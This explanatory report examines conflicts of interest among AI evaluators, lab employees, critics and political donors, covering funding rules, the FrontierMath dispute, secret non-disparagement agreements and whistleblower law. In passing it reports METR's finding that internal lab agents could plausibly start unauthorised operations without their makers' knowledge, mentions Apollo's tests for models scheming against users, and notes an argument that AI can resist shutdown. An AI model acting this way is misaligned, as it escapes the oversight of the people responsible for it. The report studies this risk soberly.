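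METR gives up a lot by refusing these gifts. Barnes explained that judging the labs' safety arguments requires people who could otherwise work at a lab, and that METR's fundraising limits how many of them it can hire. As lab pay rises, METR has to compete for staff without donations from the people most able and perhaps most willing to give.

The rule also has gaps. It covers employees but not investors, and METR has taken money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances. METR also accepts grants from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's. Unless METR's detailed policy prevents it, an Anthropic employee's donation might reach METR through such a fund because the fund's managers would choose the recipient, though they would still know which donors they hoped to please.

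Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models scheme against their users, thinks labs should pay for evaluations. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for the market price, as evaluators in established industries do. It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

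These rules are sensible, and a fee for a defined job creates less gratitude than a gift might. But evaluators can still hope for another contract, and that kind of hope swayed what advisers told their clients in the experiment by Moore and colleagues. Both METR and Apollo depend on labs for access, but Apollo also depends on them for income. Apollo may be less exposed to donors' wishes, however, so the choice between the two funding arrangements is partly about which dependence does more harm.

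Epoch takes money from donors and has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch says it looks for projects whose results it can publish with full editorial independence, and tries to charge at least what an industry consultant would. In March 2026, Transformer found that three other nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had not published any policy on donations from lab staff. They may have good private rules, but outsiders can't hold them to those rules without seeing them.

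| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Donations from lab employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it, but uses free access to models | Refuses them |
| Apollo Research | Charges for evaluations; refuses other grants and investments from companies it evaluates | Published norms set no specific rule |
| Epoch AI | Accepts payment for commissioned work | Funding page sets no limit |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Varies | No published policy as of March 2026 |
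| Tarbell, which publishes Transformer | Refuses contributions from frontier developers | Does not currently accept them |

Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list, though they may own index funds. The rules don't apply to the donors who fund the grants that staff recommend.

### What access costs

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but the most important decisions come earlier, when a lab is using the model internally or considering its release. At that stage, outside evaluators can test it only if the lab gives them access. METR's work shows how much freedom evaluators have had to give up for this access, and how much they have since regained.

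METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says these tests should not be considered audits, because METR had no right or duty to share its findings outside the labs and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Some later arrangements required METR to submit its reports to the company for approval.

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the labs could run without their makers' knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and let it read the models' raw reasoning. The labs could decide which confidential facts METR disclosed, but not whether it published the report. METR reached a conclusion that was unflattering to the labs, which was that the agents could plausibly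 have started small unauthorised operations, although they could not have made those operations very hard to stop.

METR also let each company withdraw, without any announcement, at any point before approving the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined, got an alarming result and pulled out, readers would not have known. The companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

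METR acknowledged that it agreed to this because its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this dependence affected its choices, including how hard it argued against removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

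Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions. But the practice would be harder to defend if METR demanded stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. The decision to avoid comparisons seems like a bigger problem. A finding that one company is more careless than its rivals would hurt that company more than a warning about all four, and it would be more useful to customers and regulators.

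One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the lab does. That is probably right while testing is voluntary, although labs benefit from a respected outsider's approval and would gain little from the approval of an evaluator nobody believed.

Secrecy makes these judgements harder to check even inside METR. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which also apply to information about funding and relationships with labs. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename. This reduces leaks, and labs would be unlikely to share their models without it, but fewer colleagues can then question a lenient conclusion.

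Several labs also give METR free use of their models for general research. This dependence is easier to fix than reliance on labs for access to unreleased models, which a donor can't buy. A donor can pay for an evaluator's use of public models, much as Coefficient gave Epoch $600,000 for computing in July 2026.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's ties to a lab concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch created to measure how well AI models reason. Epoch announced it in November 2024, and the next month OpenAI said its o3 model had set a record on it. Few people knew then that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the answers.

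Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Epoch asked for this permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. It then disclosed the partnership without explaining who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

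Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's funding either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed that only Epoch would use their work. The funding became publicly controversial after the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied there that OpenAI's contract had limited what Epoch could say, but that Epoch should have insisted on being open with contributors. Epoch later acknowledged that the agreement had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it didn't name OpenAI.

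Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. There seems to be no public evidence that it broke this promise. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on the answers, for instance by learning which kinds of problem to practise. OpenAI's competitors had not seen the problems, so comparisons between its scores and theirs were open to doubt even if it kept its promise.

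Epoch's main protection was to be a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Besiroglu described this set as if it were already in use, but a forum user, bruce, pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that Besiroglu's colleague Elliot Glazer had said it did not exist yet. Epoch then said that it was finalising 50 such problems. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own these problems too and would receive the questions, though not the answers. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. His objection is reasonable, since a company with the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them, but withholding the solutions makes cheating more laborious and harder to do by accident.

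Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part, and to disclose both to the public from the start. It now lists its larger paid projects for labs on its website, including further work on FrontierMath for OpenAI in 2026. It continued to take OpenAI's money, so its reform depends on readers using these disclosures to judge its work.

The case suggests that the terms of a contract can damage an evaluator's credibility more than the payment does. If Epoch had announced on the first day that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see them, readers could have treated the o3 score with suitable caution. Instead, Epoch had given OpenAI a say over when the public learned of the funding.

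### Capture without instructions

Epoch had a written contract, which a journalist could ask to see. In March 2026, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum described how lab money might weaken oversight without any agreement. The effective altruism movement encouraged people to work on AI safety, some of them joined Anthropic and became rich, and they may now fund the groups that are supposed to watch the company. The critic feared that this would lead to capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee.

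Anthropic's staff can favor the same kinds of groups without anyone telling them to. Each may donate to the groups they sincerely think most useful, but they have similar information, friends and financial interests, so many will probably prefer groups whose work is compatible with the company's existence, such as those that evaluate its models or help make them safer. Groups that want to stop or restrict Anthropic will receive less. Suppose two groups each start with $10 million a year, and the first grows by 50% a year and the second by 10%. After five years they have about $76 million and $16 million a year. The second group's share of the total has fallen from half to less than a fifth, although neither group has changed its views.

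The critic allows that employees will differ. Drug company staff sometimes donate to critics of their industry, and some Anthropic employees may fund its opponents. The argument depends only on their preferences converging enough to matter. The critic also considers a group captured once its funding has weakened its ability to publish findings that threaten the donors, even if it has no such findings. That is a useful warning, but it makes capture hard to detect. If an evaluator never says anything damaging about Anthropic, it may be afraid to, or Anthropic may have done nothing damaging in the area it studied.

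To make the argument testable, the critic offered predictions for the next five years. One is that money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40% of all funding for AI safety nonprofits. With other funders giving $1.8 billion a year, this would take about $1.2 billion, or around 1% of what the founders have pledged. The prediction could easily come true, but that wouldn't show that the money had influenced anyone.

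The critic also expects groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies to grow more slowly than the rest of the field. This prediction is more relevant, but donors might pass over such groups for other reasons, such as doubts about their competence or tactics. PauseAI US might struggle to raise money from safety donors even if none of them had ever owned shares in an AI company. A better test would compare Anthropic employees' donations with those of people who are equally worried about AI but have no tie to the company. If Anthropic's staff avoided funding its critics much more often than the others did, their interests or surroundings would be a more likely explanation than the critics' quality.

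The last prediction is that METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry. It already has some support of this kind from the UK's AI Security Institute and large foundations such as Pew and Packard, as well as a small contract with the European AI Office. If its budget did fall behind, the most likely reason would be that it refuses money from lab employees. METR would then be less captured than its rivals, but the field as a whole might be more captured, because the evaluators willing to take that money would do a growing share of the testing.

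The critic would admit to being wrong if, after five years, more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic. The second condition is demanding because legislators might ignore excellent independent research. Their failure to act would therefore be weak evidence of who had funded it.

### Grantees who criticise labs

People had similar suspicions about Open Philanthropy before Anthropic became wealthy. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its senior grantmakers, responded with about thirty links to what he said was criticism of frontier AI companies by its staff and grantees. A colleague had collected the links because some people doubted that such criticism was common. Most were posts on X, and one was an essay on Anthropic's interpretability research. Muehlhauser added that several grantees had graded the labs for the Future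 of Life Institute's safety index, and that several had signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI.

Another forum user questioned some of the names. Muehlhauser's colleague checked again and found that two of the critics, Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel, did not belong on the list. They wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The user also questioned Eric Neyman's inclusion, since he worked at the Alignment Research Center, which had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of a conflict of interest. Neyman stayed on the list because Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and was willing to do so again.

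The corrections remove only a few links, and the rest are enough to refute the claim that people who take this funder's money never criticise labs in public. They can't show how many others kept quiet. Muehlhauser called the list a convenience sample, meaning his colleague gathered examples that were easy to find. The list also groups criticism of all the labs together, although Open Philanthropy's closest personal ties were to Anthropic. A grantee who criticised OpenAI in 2024 therefore had little reason to fear upsetting the funder. To find out whether the funding discourages criticism, someone would have to compare researchers of similar views and seniority with and without Coefficient grants, and count how often each group had criticised each lab.

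## What are employees and former employees free to say?

Until May 2024, many former OpenAI employees were bound by contracts that barred them from criticizing the company or mentioning the agreement, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for satisfaction. They were less free than a grantee who worries about upsetting a funder but can still decide to speak.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee papers that began with a friendly letter. Her equity would stop vesting on her last day, and she had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep what had already vested.

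Companies often offer severance pay in exchange for a release, which is a promise not to sue. OpenAI offered no new money, only the equity the employee had already earned.

In return she gave up nearly every legal claim against the company, including claims about retaliation and whistleblowing. She also promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. It also covered OpenAI's officers, directors and shareholders, so harsh words about the chief executive could break it.

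Another clause required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if, for example, her mother told a friend. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the equity along with damages and legal fees. Disputes went to private arbitration, without a judge or jury.

Under the release, she could still give information to any state or federal agency, obey a court order, and use labour rights such as organising with colleagues. But she risked losing her equity if she told a reporter that OpenAI was careless about safety.

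A month before the OpenAI story broke, Shen (2024) wrote in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that non-disparagement clauses had been standard in separation agreements for years. Shen, an attorney, thinks companies should stop using them. OpenAI's version stood out because it threatened vested equity, and a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called it "egregious and unusual". Someone who turned down OpenAI's release could lose millions of dollars that she already thought of as hers, rather than, say, three months' severance pay.

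### How the terms became public

Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign the agreement and, according to Fortune (2024), said he had given up his equity so that it would not bind him.

Not everybody before Kokotajlo seems to have signed, though some accounts claim they all did. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names several other former employees who either didn't sign or never received the offer. One former employee explained in the comments that they had nothing to lose because they had left before any of their equity vested. Kokotajlo, who talked about his situation, apparently had a great deal to lose.

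In mid-May Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the agreement. She wrote, in a passage reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May. IT Brew (2024) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the threat should never have appeared in its documents. He said he was embarrassed and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

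Four days later Vox published internal documents, including incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 for the company that handled OpenAI's staff equity. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed the papers, which gave the company sweeping powers to take equity back. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he had known all along.

Altman's signature doesn't prove he knew that his staff used the power to buy silence, because chief executives sign many papers without reading them closely. But lawyers don't usually give a company the power to confiscate pay its staff have already earned unless someone senior wants it. OpenAI's account of the timing is harder to accept. The company said its executives had noticed the problem in February and begun to fix it, yet Vox found the same terms in exit papers from 29 April, signed by the chief operating officer.

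The documents also showed how OpenAI had pressed people to sign. It gave some of them seven days instead of 60, though it extended the deadline when they objected. When employees protested at the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI warned instead that it could exclude them from tender offers, which could leave them unable to sell their shares. For someone who needs the money, that is not much better than losing the shares.

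### The release and its gaps

Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the contract, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, NBC Los Angeles reported. Under the memo's terms, Kokotajlo kept the equity he had been prepared to give up.

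Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress the company had caused. His name also appears, as general counsel, on the exit letter described above.

OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the promise was mutual. It did not name the exceptions, but commentators guessed that they were mainly the senior staff who left to found Anthropic. If so, leaders of one frontier lab may still be under contract not to criticise another, and the public can learn very little from their silence about OpenAI.

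The release emails also differed. In some, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. In others, it lifted only the bans on criticism and on poaching staff. One former employee who received the narrower version noticed that they could now criticise OpenAI but still couldn't reveal that they had ever been barred from doing so. They asked human resources for permission to mention it and got it, but others may not have asked.

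*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported their release when it appeared. The estimate comes from a list of former staff, so it is closer to a ceiling than a count. The post invited anyone who was free of the agreement to say so, on the theory that the more people did, the more noticeable the remaining silences would become. (The "canary" of the title comes from websites that state they have received no secret government order for data, and delete the statement if one arrives.)

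The list included people who had since taken jobs evaluating AI companies: Paul Christiano at the US government's testing body, Jade Leung at the British one, and Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research. One commenter doubted that the agreement would have constrained anyone in such a job, since officials avoid attacking individual companies anyway. That is a fair point about their public statements, but the public could not find out which evaluators had promised to protect a company's reputation, and a conflict of interest is especially hard to manage when nobody can mention it.

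How much the clause silenced people is uncertain, because those who signed describe it differently. Jacob Hilton, now head of the Alignment Research Center, said he signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, also signed, but doesn't think it ever occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity. She assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and lawyers have since told her the agreement was probably unenforceable. She does think signing had some effect on her, because she wanted labs to trust her to keep her word and keep secrets.

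### Anthropic's severance agreements

In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he knew from private information that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. One of Anthropic's co-founders replied on the forum that the company had never tied such an agreement to vested equity, but had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing these terms since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

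The co-founder regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on whether people could mention them, and the dispute was mostly about that description. Habryka called it a straightforward lie, because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade mentioning them. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda confirmed that he had signed a concealed agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, and added in the discussion that its ban on revealing the terms was quite explicit. He also thought the co-founder might not have known about it. Anthropic then said it wasn't denying that it had offered confidential agreements, in effect admitting that it had.

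Nanda's experience also shows that Anthropic's practice differed from OpenAI's. He had worked at Anthropic for six months and had no equity to lose. Anthropic offered him cash to sign, and he could have refused it and kept everything he had earned. In hindsight, he thinks he undervalued his freedom to speak and never seriously considered refusing. When he asked Anthropic to release him, it lifted both the non-disparagement clause and the secrecy requirement.

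The agreements don't seem to have covered everyone. Severance usually goes to people a company dismisses, and at least one employee who left Anthropic in 2023 said he received no such offer. A participant who had founded a startup pointed out that both clauses appear in the standard templates lawyers give new companies. A critic later reported that Anthropic had refused at least one employee's request to drop the clause, though that claim rests on an unnamed source.

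Anthropic treated departing employees much better than OpenAI did, but the secrecy at both companies did similar harm to outsiders. Suppose 40 of 100 people who leave a lab have a serious criticism of it, and half of those would publish it if free to do so. Without any agreements, the public would hear from 20 critics. If 90 of the 100 sign secret agreements and keep to them, the public would hear from about two and reasonably conclude that hardly anyone has a complaint. If the agreements had been public, readers could at least have taken them into account.

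Anthropic was also slow to tell the public. It says it was already removing the terms in June, soon after OpenAI's became a scandal, but it disclosed this only after Habryka had spoken. Less is known about exit terms at the other frontier labs. Meta has relied on a non-disparagement clause in at least one prominent case. In March 2025 an arbitrator temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company, because of a severance agreement she had signed years earlier. Her book was mostly about social media, but AI staff could face the same kind of clause.

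### What still holds people back

Barnes thinks that other pressures, confidentiality first among them, do more than non-disparagement clauses to keep criticism of labs quiet. A former employee who saw an alarming test result inside a lab usually can't reveal it, even if her exit agreement lets her criticize the company. OpenAI's release defined confidential information to include the company's strategies, staffing and practices, and required the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose any of it. A former employee who had won the right to call OpenAI reckless could still have been unable to explain why she thought so. This may be one reason warnings from departing researchers can sound vague.

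Labs have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker, and competitors could benefit from details of training methods. But a company that decides what counts as confidential can also hide information that would embarrass it, and outsiders can't tell when it is doing so.

The second item on Barnes's list is the informal power of labs. A lab can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, apply its confidentiality rules to her more strictly, or make life harder for her friends who still work there. None of this requires a contract, and the critic may never be able to prove that it happened. Barnes also mentions a more respectable motive: many researchers want to be neutral experts and don't want to look like campaigners.

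Control over share sales gives a private company further leverage. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to reduce any conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but there were only occasional chances to sell, and OpenAI didn't let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. Anthropic's listing should end most of this leverage over vested shares once the lock-up expires, but OpenAI will keep it as long as it stays private.

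An employee who can't speak publicly might report a concern inside the company. An Anthropic employee said in 2024 that staff who believed the company was breaking its safety policy could report this anonymously through an outside platform, even after leaving. The report went to a co-founder. Anyone who didn't trust him could go to the board of directors instead, where the person responsible was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The employee was confident that she would handle a complaint about her brother fairly, but accepted that others might be uncomfortable with this and said he would suggest adding another director. Anonymous reporting also offers limited protection to someone if only they could have made the report.

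### The terms Joe Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic

Before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith settled what he could publish. He needs the company's approval for writing that is specifically about his work there, such as the document that sets out Claude's character. He can write about anything else, including AI, without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to keep Anthropic's communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI.

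These terms seem generous for a company in such a competitive business. Carlsmith described them in a post that also warned that Anthropic might play a part in destroying humanity's future. Few employers would be happy to see a new recruit publish such a warning. He showed the post to the company before publishing it.

But Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval to discuss how it decides what values to give Claude, which is the subject outsiders would most like to hear about from him. The public can already read many opinions about AI risk in general, but very few people can describe how Anthropic makes these decisions and whether it makes them carefully. If he concluded that the work was going badly, he would need the company's permission to explain this in any detail.

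The duty to give notice carries no veto, but it may still influence a writer, because the communications team sees his plans early and has an interest in softening them. Carlsmith recognised that he could also be restricted by informal pressure, confidential information, a lack of time, and the extra scrutiny that readers give to anyone who works at an AI company. He wrote that if he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted to, he would treat this as a strong reason to leave. That is a better safeguard than a general resolution to be candid, but it depends on his noticing the change in himself, which the research on bias suggests is hard.

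He also warned readers not to infer much from his silence, because he would not feel obliged to defend Anthropic or to speak up whenever he disagreed with it. He negotiated from a strong position because he had an established reputation and could work elsewhere. A junior engineer might not think to ask for the same terms, or might not get them.

### What the law protects

In June 2024, a few weeks after the OpenAI scandal, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it mainly covers illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

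The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

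The last request is the most demanding for companies, because one employee could decide alone that the other channels had failed and then publish something useful to competitors or criminals. Without it, though, a lab could ignore a complaint and rely on confidentiality to keep the matter quiet. Hilton and Kokotajlo signed, as did Nanda, who by then worked at Google DeepMind. Nanda was asking companies to give up agreements like the one he had signed with Anthropic, and he was not yet free to mention that his existed.

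Legislators have since addressed part of the complaint. The table compares a California law, a US congressional bill as introduced, and the European Union's rules.

| Measure | Who may speak | About what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk; violations of the act itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate |
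| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal the technology | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public only under strict conditions |

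SB 53 improves on older laws by protecting some warnings about lawful conduct, but the conduct must pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers only some employees. A safety tester who finds that a model can help build a biological weapon may report it to the attorney general. A billing engineer who comes across the same result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts. SB 53 protects neither of them if they go to a newspaper.

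Disclosures about a company's broken promises can fall outside these rules. In 2023, for example, OpenAI said it would commit 20% of its computing power over four years to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power. An employee who revealed the true figures at the time would have been disclosing confidential information, and breaking such a promise is not obviously illegal.

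SB 53 would now give her a better case if the promise appeared in the safety framework that large developers must publish and follow, because breaking it could violate the act. But the company writes the framework and may revise it. Once it has removed a commitment, as Anthropic did with several in February 2026, ignoring that commitment no longer violates the act.

The federal bill would reach further, since it covers contractors and sets no threshold of deaths or damage. An employee would still have to show that she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific, which is difficult when experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The European directive protects disclosures to the press only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. It requires a suspected breach of the rules, although conduct that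 defeats their purpose can count. It may also be of little help to an employee in San Francisco whose American employer dismissed her.

Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares. American law forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud on shareholders. A false safety claim in a prospectus might count as such fraud, but an accurate disclosure that the company was taking an enormous risk would not.

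### Speaking with the company's approval

Staff at AI labs sometimes speak publicly about the dangers of their work. In July 2026 some of them backed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it, so their employees who signed were agreeing with their employers. The letter is evidence that staff at those companies could speak on the subject, but it provides little evidence about what would happen to someone whose message the company disliked.

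The "Statement on Superintelligence" of October 2025 called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, although such a ban would stop work that their employers consider central to their plans.

Several people at companies with thousands of staff signed the statement, but their signatures don't show how many others agreed and kept quiet. When a reader asked Carlsmith why his name was missing, he said he supported the right kind of global ban but had doubts about the condition on public support, and might still sign. Most of his colleagues have never had to explain, so outsiders can't tell who disagreed with the statement and who was afraid to sign it.

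## What interests do critics and sceptics outside the labs have?

People who have never worked for an AI company need no permission to criticise one, but they may still gain money or standing from being believed. It is useful to ask the same questions about them as about a lab employee with shares, especially how much they have at stake and what they said before they acquired the interest.

### Campaigners and former staff

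Campaign groups depend on donations from people who are worried about AI, which gives their staff a reason to report selectively. If ten test results come out in a month, they can send supporters only the two most alarming without inventing anything, and a colleague who keeps bringing up the other eight will probably be unpopular. This interest is at least easy to see. Few people would mistake PauseAI US for a neutral party, so readers can discount what it says.

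The interests of former lab employees are harder to classify, because they depend on which lab the person has shares in and what the person criticises. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his OpenAI equity, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, still has shares in OpenAI. Criticism of OpenAI from either man goes against his financial interest, unless he has since sold his shares. Criticism of Anthropic might slightly help an OpenAI shareholder, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor. Most warnings about AI in general would, if anything, lower the value of both companies.

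### Elon Musk and OpenAI

Elon Musk has the most obvious conflict of any prominent critic. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, gave it about $40 million, and left its board because he was also working on AI at Tesla. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked labs to stop training more powerful systems for six months. He set up a rival lab, xAI, the same month, and a pause would have helped xAI because it had not yet trained a model.

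A year later Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. According to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*, he wanted the court to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, undo OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary company, and make its for-profit arm pay up to $180 billion to its nonprofit parent. Musk would not have received the payment, but the other two demands would have badly hurt a competitor that was preparing to sell shares. Two days before the trial, he emailed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about settling. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would be the most hated men in America by the end of the week. That sounds more like a personal feud than an effort to defend charity law, though he may have had both motives.

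The trial did little to settle whether Musk was right. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports. OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the case was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but it established only that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. The court did not consider his fears about the technology either. According to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off*, the judge told him, "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case."

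Musk expressed fears about AI years before he founded xAI, which is some evidence that they are sincere. He has been less consistent in objecting to profit. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's lawyers produced evidence that he agreed in 2018 that the company would probably need a for-profit arm with major investors.

Musk's complaint about OpenAI's structure could be valid whether or not he was sincere. California's attorney general had no AI company to promote, and his office also spent months in tense negotiations over the conversion. OpenAI eventually agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Anyone who dismissed the complaint in 2024 because it came from a competitor would have missed a real problem.

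### Investors and political money

Some people who call the risks exaggerated have large investments in AI. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested billions of dollars in AI start-ups. In a 2023 essay, he argued that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error, because software has no evolved drive to survive. He also wrote that some people who warn about AI are paid to be pessimists and that readers should treat their statements accordingly.

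The remark about pay applies at least as well to Andreessen, but his investments don't determine whether his argument about evolution is right, so it still needs an answer. The usual reply is that a system doesn't need an urge to survive to resist being switched off, because it can pursue almost any goal better while it is running.

Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws on AI. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*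 (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the group planned advertisements about subjects such as the economy and immigration, which might not mention AI. Voters can't take the donors' interest in AI policy into account if the advertisements don't mention AI.

On the other side, the Public First network supports stricter rules. Sledge's (2026) analysis of campaign records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* found that its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who personally gave $1 million. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

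Both networks claimed success after the November elections. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These win rates are a poor measure of the networks' influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost certain to win anyway.

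Staff and voters have limited this spending somewhat. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a second gift of $25 million after heavy protest from OpenAI employees. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* reports that Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political groups.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) had wrongly described the first gift as money for a super PAC, and many other outlets made the same mistake.

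Neither organisation had corrected the reports. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer points out that the confusion probably helped Public First, because politicians thought a rich company was behind its campaign spending. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second gift, it said that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence any candidate's election.

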